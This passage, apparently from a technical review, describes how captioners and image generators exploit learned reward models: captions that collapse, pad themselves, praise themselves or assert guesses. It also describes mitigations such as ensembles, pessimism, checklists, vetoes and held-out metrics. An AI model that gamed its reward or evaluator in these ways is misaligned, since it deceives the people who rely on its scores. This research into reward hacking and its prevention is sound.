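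With UnifiedReward as the judge, the captions shrank throughout training until the captioner wrote only ":description". Xing and colleagues attribute this to UnifiedReward's training data, which included many captions from text-to-image datasets. Those captions are typically short and name only the main objects. UnifiedReward evidently still preferred short captions despite the instruction to reward comprehensive ones.

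With Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the judge, the captions grew longer because this model favoured long answers, even when much of the text was unrelated to the image. One caption for a bar chart of survey results has ten numbered headings, followed by two paragraphs praising the caption itself as "an excellent example of how to approach and describe an image". It also gives 51% for people aged 50 to 64, where the chart shows 92%.

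The team then used a test called Prism to measure how useful the captions were. In Prism, a captioner describes an image, and a language model that can't see the image answers benchmark questions from the description. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three of the eleven benchmarks (charts, infographics and visual mathematics problems) and the average over all eleven.

| Reward used in training | ChartQA | InfoVQA | We-Math | Average |
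|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting captioner) | 65.6 | 40.2 | 54.4 | 39.9 |
| UnifiedReward | 54.9 | 33.6 | 58.2 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B as judge | 71.4 | 49.3 | 54.3 | 42.5 |
| CapRL's question answering | 80.5 | 64.8 | 60.1 | 48.3 |

The UnifiedReward figures probably come from a version saved before the captioner's final collapse into writing only "description", since that word alone would not be enough to answer 55% of questions about charts. The losses are largest on charts and infographics, where a short caption has to leave out most of the numbers, which fits the team's explanation.

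The captioner trained on Qwen2.5-VL-3B exploited its judge but still became more useful than the starting model. Prism may overstate that improvement because it doesn't penalise irrelevant text as long as the answering model can find the facts it needs.

### Answering questions from the caption alone

CapRL's own reward applies the idea behind Prism to training. The idea is that a good caption lets someone who can't see the image answer questions about it.

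The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B first writes five multiple-choice questions for each image. The much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B then attempts every question four times with the options shuffled, both with the image and without it. Xing and colleagues keep the questions that the smaller model usually gets right with the image and usually gets wrong without it, which leaves about 75,000 images with usable questions.

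During training, the captioner writes several captions for an image without seeing the questions. A small text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, reads one caption at a time and answers questions drawn at random from that image's set. The reward is its accuracy:

reward = number of correct answers / number of questions asked

If the text-only model answers eight times and is right six times, the caption's reward is 0.75.

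Xing and colleagues found that repeated questioning and question filtering both helped. The answering model tends to favour certain option positions, so the team shuffles the options and asks several times. Asking four times per caption instead of once raised the average Prism score across five benchmarks from 47.3 to 48.4. Training on questions that had failed the filter lowered the average by about 1.1 points. If a model can guess the answer from the question's wording, a caption earns the reward regardless of what it describes.

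The captioner needs few questions per image. With one question per image for 20,000 images, the average on the same five benchmarks rose from 40.6 to 48.0, and with three it rose only to 48.5. A likely reason is that the captioner can't predict which detail a question will concern, so it has to describe any detail that might be asked about.

CapRL's score of 48.3 in the table matches Qwen2.5-VL-72B's, a captioner with about 24 times as many parameters. However, the Prism test has the same form as CapRL's training reward, and its answering model is a fine-tuned version of the one used in training. The comparison therefore favours CapRL over captioners trained on judges.

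A pretraining experiment gives more independent evidence. Xing and colleagues took two existing collections of about a million captioned images each, replaced the captions with CapRL's, and trained vision-language models on them. These models looked at images directly to answer questions. Replacing the captions raised the average score over twelve benchmarks from 56.7 to 58.7 for one collection and from 57.1 to 59.9 for the other. CapRL's captions therefore contain useful information, although the experiment did not include captions from the judge-trained models.

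### Self-praise and length under CapRL

Changing the reward did not remove the self-praise. Huang and colleagues found that CapRL's captions frequently ended with the claim that they gave a text model "sufficient information to answer any related questions about the image". The caption from the model trained on Qwen2.5-VL-3B's ratings contains a very similar claim about a "pure text model", although the judge's instructions never mention one. The wording may therefore come from something the two training runs shared, such as the instruction given to the captioner.

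If so, CapRL's reward did not create the habit of self-praise, but it did little to discourage it. A sentence of self-praise does not lower the reward if the answering model can still find the relevant facts. It might even raise the reward. The answering model can decline to answer when a caption lacks the information, but an assurance that the caption is complete could lead it to guess instead, and some guesses will be right. Neither paper tests this possibility.

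When Yang and colleagues extended the method to video in CapRL++, captions kept growing to cover more possible questions. Over 30% became so long that the software cut them off. The team added a second reward that is 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens, falls linearly to 0 at 3,072, and stays at 0 for longer captions. Caption length then stabilised, and the captioner did about as well on several video benchmarks with shorter text.

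The 2,048-token limit keeps captions from growing indefinitely but leaves plenty of room for padding. It allows roughly 1,500 English words, so a captioner can add several sentences to a 300-word caption about the caption's own quality without losing any reward.

Question answering also does little to discourage false details. Suppose the captioner rates a jacket as probably green. If there is a question about the colour, a wrong answer and no answer both score zero, so stating the guess can only help. If no question covers the jacket, a mistake doesn't lower the score unless it causes the answering model to get another question wrong.

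CapRL++'s results on video are consistent with this incentive. On Dream-1K, a set of video descriptions, training made captions longer and raised recall from 33.4% to 45.4%, but precision, the share of statements judged to be supported, fell from 89.4% to 82.3%. On a test of how well captions describe objects, recall rose from 29.9% to 54.8% and precision fell from 80.3% to 70.6%.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that longer captions contain more errors, but say many details counted against the captioner may be correct and just missing from the reference captions. Such omissions can't easily explain the whole decline, because they had already replaced Dream-1K's references with denser ones and relaxed the matching for plausible details. For still images, they report that factual accuracy rose slightly, from 79.3 to 80.5, while coverage rose much more, from 59.3 to 73.7.

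*CCCaption* (2026) notes the same imbalance. It lists verbosity and severe hallucinations among the problems reinforcement learning has brought to captioning, and proposes separate rewards for completeness and correctness.

### Pass-or-fail criteria for each image

RubiCap replaces the judge's overall score with a checklist for each image. Five vision-language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, describe the image, and so does the untrained captioner. Gemini 2.5 Pro then receives the image and all six captions. It accepts a detail as correct if at least three of the five models describe it, and lists the accepted details that the captioner missed or got wrong. Each failure becomes a criterion that a new caption can pass or fail.

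Critical failures, such as naming the wrong main subject, have a weight of 3. Important gaps, such as a missing secondary object, have a weight of 2, and minor ones have a weight of 1. During training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text-only model, checks each caption against the criteria without seeing the image:

score = total weight of the criteria passed / total weight of all the criteria

One of the paper's examples is a cake with the inscription "24 CARROT CAKE". Suppose the untrained captioner called it a pie (weight 3) and left out the inscription and the candles (weight 2 each) and the pattern on the plate (weight 1). A new caption that identifies the cake and includes the inscription scores 5/8, or 0.63. One that still calls it a pie but mentions the candles and the pattern scores 3/8, or 0.38. With equal weights, both captions would score 0.50.

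Writing the checklists for 50,000 images cost about $628, or 1.3 cents per image, partly because Gemini writes them only once, before training. The checklists describe the mistakes of the untrained captioner, so a caption with a new kind of mistake that appears during training may still pass every criterion. Huang and colleagues leave updating the checklists for future work.

### A captioner that praised itself

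For comparison, Huang and colleagues trained captioners on three simpler rewards. One was the word-overlap metric ROUGE-L. For the other two, they prompted Qwen2.5-VL-7B to rate captions from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and quality, either with or without a reference caption.

The table shows how often each trained captioner beat its starting version on 500 test images. GPT-4.1 made the comparisons, following the rules of the CapArena benchmark. The columns give the captioner's size in billions of parameters.

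| Reward used in training | 2 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 52.2% | 54.0% | 59.6% |
| Judge's rating, no reference | 57.2% | 64.0% | 66.2% |
| Judge's rating, with reference | 9.0% | 7.8% | 67.2% |
| RubiCap's criteria | 61.6% | 68.6% | 70.8% |

When the judge had a reference caption, the two smaller captioners stopped describing the picture on most test images and wrote sentences such as "This image description is absolutely correct and complete." The judge gave these captions high scores. The 3-billion-parameter model's average on nine tests of image understanding also fell, from 77.6 to 47.3, compared with 76.1 when it was trained on RubiCap's criteria instead.

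Huang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the vagueness of an overall judgement, which leaves room for shortcuts. That can't be the full explanation, because the ratings without a reference were just as vague and caused no collapse. The largest captioner also avoided collapse with the same judge and instructions. A vague rating can evidently be exploited, but whether a captioner learns to exploit it depends on details that nobody has yet identified.

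Excluding the collapses, RubiCap beats the ratings without a reference by a modest 4.4 to 4.6 percentage points at every model size. Each win rate has a standard error of about two points, and the 3-billion-parameter RubiCap model's win rate varies between 66.4% and 69.0% in the team's other experiments. Chance could explain one gap of this size, but it is less likely to explain three similar gaps.

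Captions from RubiCap's 3-billion-parameter model also beat CapRL's in 62% of comparisons on one dataset and 59% on another. Huang and colleagues report that CapRL's captions fell to exactly zero on SPECS, a CLIP-based score for long captions. But CapRL's captions beat the starting model's 59% of the time on one of those datasets, so the zero looks more like a technical failure than evidence of bad captions, perhaps because the captions were too long for the scorer.

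### What people thought of RubiCap's captions

Huang and colleagues also asked expert annotators to compare captions from five sources without telling them which source each caption came from. The annotators chose the 7-billion-parameter RubiCap model's captions in 70% of the comparisons that included them. Against Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the largest model in the study, RubiCap won 61% of the time, with ties counted as half a win. The annotators also rated RubiCap's captions higher overall than the human-written reference captions, although they found the human captions more precise in counting objects.

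This is good evidence that training on the criteria produced captions people like. It is weaker evidence that the criteria are a better reward than a judge's rating, because the study did not include any of the captioners trained on those ratings. Those models were close to RubiCap in GPT-4.1's comparisons, so people might have liked their captions almost as much.

Some of RubiCap's gain probably comes from information supplied by the five larger models. The win rate was 67.6% with criteria based on all five models' captions and 58.2% with criteria based on one model's. In another experiment, the captioner rewrote its own captions to satisfy the criteria and then learned to imitate the results, without reinforcement learning. Its win rate was 64.0%, the same as when it was trained on the judge's ratings without a reference.

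### Checking single claims in video captions

RubiCap's checklists cover only selected details. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CuRe, a method that aims to check everything a caption asserts. CuRe uses the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-235B to split a video caption into single claims, such as "the man picks up a cup", and check each one against frames from the video. The model then matches the supported claims with those in a reference caption by Gemini 3.0 Pro.

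A supported claim that matches the reference gets full credit, a supported claim that the reference lacks gets half, and an unsupported claim gets nothing. If "extra" is the number of supported claims that the reference lacks, then:

precision = (matched + 0.5 × extra) / all claims in the caption

recall = (matched + 0.5 × capped extra) / (reference claims + 0.5 × capped extra)

reward = 0.7 × precision + 0.3 × recall − length penalty

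The cap is the number of reference claims that the caption missed. The team found that without it, captioners could raise their recall by adding correct but redundant details. The length penalty starts when a caption has more than 1.5 times as many claims as the reference and grows to a maximum of 0.2.

Suppose the reference has six claims and a caption has ten, of which four match the reference, four are supported extras and two are unsupported. Each supported extra counts as half a claim, so precision is 6/10, or 0.60. The number of extras that count towards recall is capped at the number of reference claims the caption missed. That is two here, so recall is 5/7, or 0.71. After a length penalty of 0.03, the reward is 0.60. If the captioner adds 20 true but trivial claims, precision falls to 0.53, recall stays at 0.71 and the length penalty reaches its maximum, which reduces the reward to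 0.39. Without the cap, the added claims would have raised recall from 0.75 to 0.89.

CuRe calculates precision and recall separately for ten kinds of claim, then takes weighted averages. Actions and interactions have the largest weight because video captions most often describe them in too little detail.

To test the method, Gao, Dong and colleagues took a captioner trained to imitate Gemini's captions and trained copies of it on different rewards. The table shows results on DREAM-1K. Yang and colleagues' video figures also come from DREAM-1K, but the two sets aren't comparable because Yang and colleagues used different reference captions.

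| Reward used in training | Precision | Recall | F1 (combined score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 31.4 | 38.8 | 34.7 |
| One score for the whole caption | 36.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 |
| CuRe, precision only | 43.1 | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| CuRe, recall only | 36.4 | 39.9 | 38.1 |
| CuRe, both | 48.2 | 36.3 | 41.4 |

CuRe improved precision far more than a single score for the whole caption did, with a small loss of recall. CapRL++ had the opposite effect, which suggests that how a reward treats false claims strongly affects what the captioner learns. Training on the whole-caption score did not cause a collapse here either, and it worked better than imitation alone.

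The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because each result comes from one training run. The combined reward raised precision five points more than a reward for precision alone did, which is hard to explain unless the combined reward's two parts help each other or results vary a lot between runs. Training took about 2,000 GPU-hours, which limited how many repeat runs and alternative checking models the team could try.

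### How much narrower questions help

These experiments mostly compare different ways of questioning general-purpose models. UnifiedReward was the only judge trained specifically as a reward model, and Xing and colleagues don't say how much of that training used human preferences. The researchers only prompted the other judges, including the text-only models in CapRL and RubiCap and the claim checker in CuRe. A judge trained on many human ratings of long captions might be harder to exploit than any of these judges.

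Dividing a judgement into smaller parts doesn't help by itself. Huang and colleagues also trained a captioner on four fixed criteria for every image: clarity, conciseness, informativeness with coherence, and the absence of self-praise. The judge saw the image and rated each criterion separately. The captioner beat its starting version 55.6% of the time, less often than a captioner trained on a single overall rating. None of the four criteria covered whether the caption was true, and penalising self-praise doesn't show the captioner what to describe instead.

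RubiCap's criteria work better because they name particular things in the image, which makes each check so simple that a more powerful checker adds almost nothing. When Huang and colleagues replaced the text-only checker with a 72-billion-parameter model that could see the image, the win rate was 68.4%, compared with 68.6% for the text-only checker. A captioner also can't pass a check for an inscription by praising its own caption. The team saw no self-praise from RubiCap, but they trained it for only one pass through the data, so longer training might still reveal an exploit.

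Specific questions don't cover every aspect of a caption, however, and the reward doesn't correct faults that the questions miss. CapRL's answering model can use a repetitive list of facts as easily as a clear paragraph. One published CapRL caption, for a photograph of a couple on a bench, describes the same British flag under two headings. When GPT-4.1 compared whole captions on the second of Huang and colleagues' datasets, CapRL beat its starting model only 45.4% of the time, despite its large gains on Prism.

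A better general judge may also narrow the gap. In CapRL++'s video experiments, training a captioner on the ratings of a newer prompted model, Qwen3-VL, raised its Prism score from 41.2 to 44.7, while training with question answering raised it to 47.5. Training on ratings gave more than half the improvement of question answering, on a test that favours question answering. In the earlier image experiment, it gave less than a third.

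Checking every claim closes more loopholes, but it makes the reward depend on how accurately the checker perceives the image and how the captioner phrases its claims. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which has a judge find and verify the differences between a caption and a reference, warns that captioners could still learn to repeat safe details, hedge, or write in a style the judge likes. Its judge is also less likely to examine parts of the image that the reference leaves out. Hedging is especially hard to penalise. If the image shows a fox, a checker can reject "a brown dog" but not "what may be a small brown animal", which is true of both animals.

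## Ways to limit exploitation during training

A developer can either optimise the generator less or make the scorer harder to exploit. Stopping early, drawing fewer samples and adding a KL penalty limit optimisation but leave the scorer's errors in place. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked no better than stopping early would have. Retraining the scorer on new human judgements or editing it with a method like HARVE corrects some of these errors. Ensembles, pessimistic scores and combined rewards don't correct any single scorer's errors, but they change the final score so that the generator can exploit fewer of them.

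### Stopping in time

Stopping early takes no extra resources, but it gives up any improvement that a better scorer would have allowed. Choosing when to stop is difficult. Having people rate outputs from several saved versions of the generator is reliable but slow. With best-of-n, a mistake is easy to undo because the developer can draw fewer samples, whereas a developer who trains for too long has to go back to an earlier version of the generator.

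Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, automated the inspection of images from a generator trained on several scorers at once. They collected images from the early stages of collapse under each scorer and had a vision-language model summarise the typical signs. During training, GPT-4o checked new images for these signs at fixed intervals. When it found mild collapse, the system dropped the scorer responsible and resumed training from an earlier checkpoint.

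GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test samples, and the checks added only 0.4% to the cost of training. Errors can still build up over many checks. If 5% of checks on healthy images raised a false alarm, 20 independent checks would have a 64% chance of raising at least one. The agent also looks for known signs of exploitation, so it may miss a new kind.

Some training methods have a similar effect without an explicit stopping rule. Nguyen and colleagues compared several variants of DPO on summarisation under the same weak KL constraint, with a gold model as the judge. All the earlier methods overoptimised except χPO, which penalises large increases in an output's probability much more heavily than a KL penalty does. Their own method, which reweights the fixed comparisons to reflect what the generator currently writes, also avoided the decline, and they note that its penalty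 acts much like early stopping. The method does more than stop training sooner, however, because under a stronger constraint its generator moved further from its starting point than the others and performed better.

### Combining several scorers

An ensemble rates each output with several scorers and combines the results. This helps if an output that fools one scorer doesn't fool the rest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, carried out the first systematic test of ensembles against overoptimisation in language models. They compared three ways to combine the scores:

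average = sum of the scores / number of scorers

worst case = the lowest score

variance-penalised = average − λ × variance of the scores

The coefficient λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. Here are three captions with scores from three scorers, using λ = 1:

| Caption | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 | Scorer 3 | Average | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, accurate | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
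| B, exploits scorer 1 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| C, exploits all three | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The average ranks caption B above the accurate caption, while the two more cautious rules rank B below it. All three rules rank caption C first.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the comparisons, and in some runs the team reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters. They then ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples. All three rules for combining the models' scores improved the final gold score over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with correct labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging still led to overoptimisation, but the two more cautious rules did not.

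Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it until the team added a KL penalty with a β of 0.01. This penalty did not noticeably limit the generator's improvement. With a single scorer, the penalty had to be 20 times as strong to prevent overoptimisation, and the generator improved much less.

With noisy labels, the variance among the scorers grew about 2.5-fold when the generator trained on their average, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. The generator trained on the average was evidently exploiting errors peculiar to individual scorers. A developer could treat rising disagreement as a warning to stop training, but this would not reveal errors that all the scorers share.

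An ensemble of this kind takes fairly little compute to build, since the members are copies of one pretrained model and four or five were enough. But each output then needs four or five scores instead of one, which slows training.

### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preferences in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times to produce 25 reward models per task. These models were almost equally accurate on ordinary outputs, but two models from different pretraining runs chose a different best-of-16 output more than half the time.

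This diversity made the ensembles more useful. The team used best-of-n to select summaries, and a larger reward model compared them with summaries from the starting generator. Summaries selected by a single scorer won 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model raised this to 87.3%, and averaging the scores of five separately pretrained models raised it to 90%. Separate pretraining requires five pretraining runs, which few developers could afford with large models.

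Even the more diverse ensembles rewarded some exploits unanimously. In the preference data for a chatbot, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning on the ensemble, about half the chatbot's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the source text. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries instead became short and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near their training examples, but that far from those examples the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

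*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a general version of this for ensembles that average their members' scores. As the ensemble grows, the members' independent errors cancel out, and the generator approaches the one that would result from optimising only the part of the score that all members share. If that shared part is biased, adding members doesn't remove the bias.

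Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much correlated errors reduce the benefit. Suppose J scorers have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent scorers:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, four scorers are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and adding more scorers can never raise that number above two. Afrin and Shihab estimated an effective number of about 1.5 for a real panel of four. The true figure may be higher, because they used another learned scorer in place of true quality, and noise in that scorer can't be distinguished from an error shared by the whole panel.

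An ensemble with an effective number of 1.5 independent models offers limited protection. Suppose the ensemble's error has variance v and tails no heavier than a bell curve's. In best-of-n selection, the winning output's score then exceeds its true quality by at most √(2 × v × ln n) on average. Dividing v by 1.5 lowers this limit by 18%, the same reduction as choosing among 100 outputs instead of 1,000.

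An error that all the scorers share can't be detected from their scores alone. If every scorer rates a caption 0.3 points too high, the scores are the same as they would be for a caption that was 0.3 points better. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as human ratings.

Afrin and Shihab also compared six rules for choosing among the same 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Averaging five scorers selected a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, four other ways of combining them did so for 9.2% to 10.8%, and the best single scorer did so for 7.5%. Chance could explain the difference between averaging and any other rule. The generator was so weak that only about 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32, so the test would have detected only a large advantage.

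Eisenstein and colleagues likewise found that averaging usually did about as well as any other rule. The clearest evidence for the cautious rules comes from Coste and colleagues, who used much stronger selection and randomly reversed labels. Random label errors may make the scorers' mistakes more independent than they are with human data, which would make disagreement between scorers a better warning sign.

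### Pessimism where the scorer has little data

The worst-case and variance-penalised rules are forms of pessimism, since they lower the score of an output when its quality is uncertain. A generator then gains little by moving towards outputs unlike those the scorer was trained on. However, a new and better kind of output also gets a low score until people have rated something similar. Pessimism also depends on a good estimate of uncertainty, and an ensemble whose members extrapolate in the same way will underestimate it on some outputs. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore recommend methods that account for how far an output is from the preference data.

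Taking the lowest score also requires the ensemble's members to score on comparable scales. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on gaps between scores for the same prompt, so one member might score every answer to a prompt five points lower than the others. That member would then always give the lowest score, and the rest of the ensemble would have no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

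*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies pessimism without a separate reward model. The method trains several generators on different parts of the preference data and uses their implicit scores as independent estimates of quality. To make the scores comparable, it subtracts each generator's average score for other outputs to the same prompt, using only outputs that generator did not train on. It then takes the lowest adjusted score, so an output with adjusted scores of 0.4, 0.3 and −0.1 counts as −0.1. The final generator is the one that would do best on these lowest scores under a KL penalty.

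Splitting the training data among the reward models in an ensemble makes their estimates more independent but leaves each model less to learn from. Coste and colleagues trained every model on all the data because training on less made the models worse.

### Fresh judgements of the optimised outputs

A scorer can learn about the generator's new outputs if people compare some of them after each round of training. Experiments by Wolf and colleagues, which used a gold model in place of the raters, help separate the benefit of fresh comparisons from the benefit of more comparisons. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. In one version, the scorer trained only on the latest round's comparisons, so it never had more data than in the first round. By the fourth round, this prevented the collapse that had followed a single round. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked better still,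 but training the scorer then took more compute with every round.

Reusing the reward models from earlier rounds worked less well than pooling the comparisons from all rounds. Averaging the models' scores, or averaging their weights to make a single model, gave about the same results as using the latest model alone. The gap narrowed when the reward models had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million. At that size, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one came close to pooling the comparisons by the fourth round.

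Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every version. Restarting each round from the original generator worked best, but it discards what the generator has learned. As a compromise, Wolf and colleagues started each new round partway between the previous round's starting point and its result. These generators improved steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover.

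Since a gold model supplied the labels, the experiments don't show what happens when raters are mistaken. Fresh comparisons would then only repeat the raters' mistakes. Retraining a captioning metric on faulty captions from a captioner that exploits it requires no new ratings, but it assumes that the human-written captions are better.

### Combining different kinds of reward

Ensembles usually contain several scorers trained for the same purpose. A composite reward combines scorers that measure different things, so a fault that one scorer misses can lower another's score. Ban, Hsu and colleagues reported a large test of this approach in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (October 2026). They trained a 27-billion-parameter reward model on about five million human votes between images from more than 100 generators, and used it to train the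 image generator FLUX.2-dev.

Five million votes did not stop the generator from exploiting this scorer. When the scorer was the only reward, Gemini 3.5 Flash, acting as judge, preferred the trained generator's images to the original generator's only 50.7% of the time, even at the best checkpoint. As training continued, the images left out more of what the prompt asked for.

The team therefore added two rewards based on yes-or-no questions, like the checklists for captions. One reward is the share of requested details that appear in the image. The other penalises unrequested additions, but only when the prompt seems to call for strict adherence. Before summing the rewards, the team expressed each one in standard deviations from its average, so that none would dominate just because its scores varied more.

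The win rate rose to 64.2% with all three rewards. More votes helped, since a reward model trained on only 10,000 votes gave a win rate of 53.7%. But when combined with the checklists, that model did at least as well as the model trained on all the votes did alone.

### Penalising known exploits

Ban and colleagues then examined 205 failures of the generator trained on the three rewards and found two recurring exploits. The generator added garbled text, and it made photographic images when the prompt had asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration. A vision-language model checked new images for both faults. To judge the drift in style, it compared each image with one that the original generator had made for the same prompt. A detected exploit cancelled any positive preference reward:

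preference reward = z − v × max(z, 0)

Here z is the preference score in standard deviations, and v is 1 if the check finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. An image 1.5 standard deviations above average gets 0 if it contains garbled text, while one 0.5 below average keeps its −0.5. Images earn no bonus for passing the check, so passing can't compensate for a worse picture.

The table shows how often Gemini preferred each trained generator's images to the original generator's on 1,000 prompts. The last column gives results when PickScore, an older public preference model, replaced the one trained on five million votes.

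| Reward | New preference model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Preference and requested details | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| All three rewards | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| All three, plus a reward for passing the exploit checks | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| All three, with the checks as a veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Average of the generators with and without the veto | 66.0% | 62.6% |

The veto worked far better than an added reward for passing the checks, but no better than leaving the checks out. With the veto, the generator seems to have gained some strengths and lost others. A larger share of its wins came from clean text and faithful details, while the generator trained without the veto did particularly well on composition and style.

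Averaging the weights of these two generators gave the best results. One had clearly lost to the original on 204 prompts and the other on 234, but only 92 of those prompts were the same, so each could make up for some of the other's failures. This requires a second training run.

People's votes support the method as a whole. In blind comparisons on the public Arena leaderboard, the original generator scored 1,133, the one trained on all three rewards scored 1,190, and the averaged one scored 1,202. The averaged generator's 69-point lead over the original corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. Its 12-point lead over the one trained on all three rewards is within the margin of error, so the votes don't show that the veto and the averaging helped.

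Each result comes from a single training run, and each row of the table reports the best of five checkpoints, as chosen by Gemini, which hides any decline later in training. The experiment therefore shows that the composite reward leads to higher peak quality, but it gives little evidence of how long the generator could train before quality fell. Like HARVE, the veto covers only faults that someone has already found.

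### A separate target for each prompt

Ba and colleagues also combined several scorers, but gave each prompt its own target. Before training, the generator makes 50 images for a prompt, and four scorers rate them. One image beats another if it scores at least as high with every scorer and higher with at least one. The method keeps every image that no other image beats, a set called the Pareto frontier. With two scorers, for example, images rated (0.8, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.7) would both stay, while one rated (0.5, 0.5) would not. Training then reduces the squared distance between the scores of new images and the scores of the frontier images for the same prompt.

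The paper attributes reward hacking partly to earlier methods' use of one global target for all prompts. That explanation is doubtful for the loss it describes, which subtracts the scores from a constant, because the constant does not affect the direction of training. The new targets more likely help by weakening the push for higher scores as an image approaches scores known to be achievable for its prompt. If so, they mainly limit optimisation pressure and do not correct the scorers.

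The method also removes unreliable scorers. Based on GPT-4o's checks, the team dropped CLIP and HPS, which had predicted people's choices between images with 60% and 73% accuracy, and kept ICT and HP, which had about 88% accuracy. From then on, the targets could rise as the generator found better images. By the end, 48% of images beat the original generator's on both remaining scorers, compared with 36% for a generator trained on HP alone and 34% for one trained with fixed targets and no checks. Both scorers were also training rewards, so people still need to confirm these gains.

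Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred the new method's images to the original generator's 76% of the time, and to those from training on a weighted sum of all four scorers 80% of the time. They preferred them to images from the generator trained on HP alone only 61% of the time. Choosing a good scorer therefore seems to account for much of the improvement, and it is simpler than the full method, in which preparing the targets takes about 12% of the training time.

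## Evaluating captioners when the score has been a target

Training a captioner on a score, or using the score to select its captions, can raise that score by more than the captions improve. In the earlier example of selection on random error, the highest-scoring of 10 captions averaged 2.2 in score but only 1.1 in quality. Suppose captioner B selects its captions this way, while captioner A writes one caption per image and averages 1.3 in both score and quality. B scores far higher than A, although A's captions are better on average.

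One remedy is to use a held-out scorer that played no part in training or selecting either captioner. This works only if its errors are largely unrelated to the first scorer's. The first scorer overrates B's selected captions by an average of 1.1. If the two scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second scorer overrates those captions by half as much and gives B about 1.65, which is still higher than A's score. In this example, the second scorer wrongly ranks B above A whenever the correlation exceeds about 0.2.

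### Metrics and people disagree about selected translations

The cleanest evidence on how much scorers share their errors comes from translation. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) generated 128 translations of each text with the language model Gemini 1.0 Pro and used a metric to select one. For metrics that need a reference, they used minimum Bayes risk decoding, and for reference-free metrics, they took the translation with the highest score. They did this with 17 metrics across 14 language pairs, although three of the metrics cover only African or Indian languages. They then scored each set of selected translations with the other metrics as well as the one used to select it.

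The table shows some of the results, with greedy decoding, the model's ordinary output, in the first row. MetricX and its reference-free version, MetricX-QE, are learned metrics that count errors, so lower is better. XCOMET-XXL and COMET22 belong to COMET, another family of learned metrics. The last column, chrF, measures overlapping character sequences.

| Translations chosen by | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | COMET22 | BLEURT | chrF |
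|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (greedy) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 76.6 | 50.3 |
| MetricX-QE | 0.90 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 49.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 76.6 | 50.4 |
| COMET22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 78.1 | 55.3 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 77.8 | 58.6 |

Each metric in the table gives its best score to the translations selected with it. Selecting with one metric also improves scores on related metrics. For example, selecting with MetricX raises XCOMET-XXL by 3.2 points, so someone who used XCOMET-XXL as a held-out scorer would conclude that the translations had improved.

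Raters used professional-style error annotation to mark the errors in translations of 400 texts for each of six language pairs. A single rater handled all the versions of any one text, so a strict rater could not penalise one method more than another. Translations chosen by a single metric were not generally better than those from greedy decoding. In four cases they were significantly worse, including MetricX for Chinese to English and MetricX-QE for English to Malayalam, although other learned metrics had rated these translations significantly better than the greedy ones.

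Word overlap was not a reliable correction. The translations that MetricX chose scored much lower on chrF than greedy ones (50.3 against 57.2), but the raters found no such general decline. A metric like chrF penalises any rewording, good or bad, so it can underrate optimised outputs where a learned metric overrates them.

The annotations also suggest that the learned metrics missed accuracy errors. In Chinese user reviews, choosing translations by MetricX score cut the penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 per text but raised the penalty for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. In one review, a seller says that an item has not been sent yet and will go out in the afternoon. Selecting by either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL gave a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. COMET22 and CometKiwi scored that translation lower than the greedy one, so evaluating with either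 of them would have exposed this mistake.

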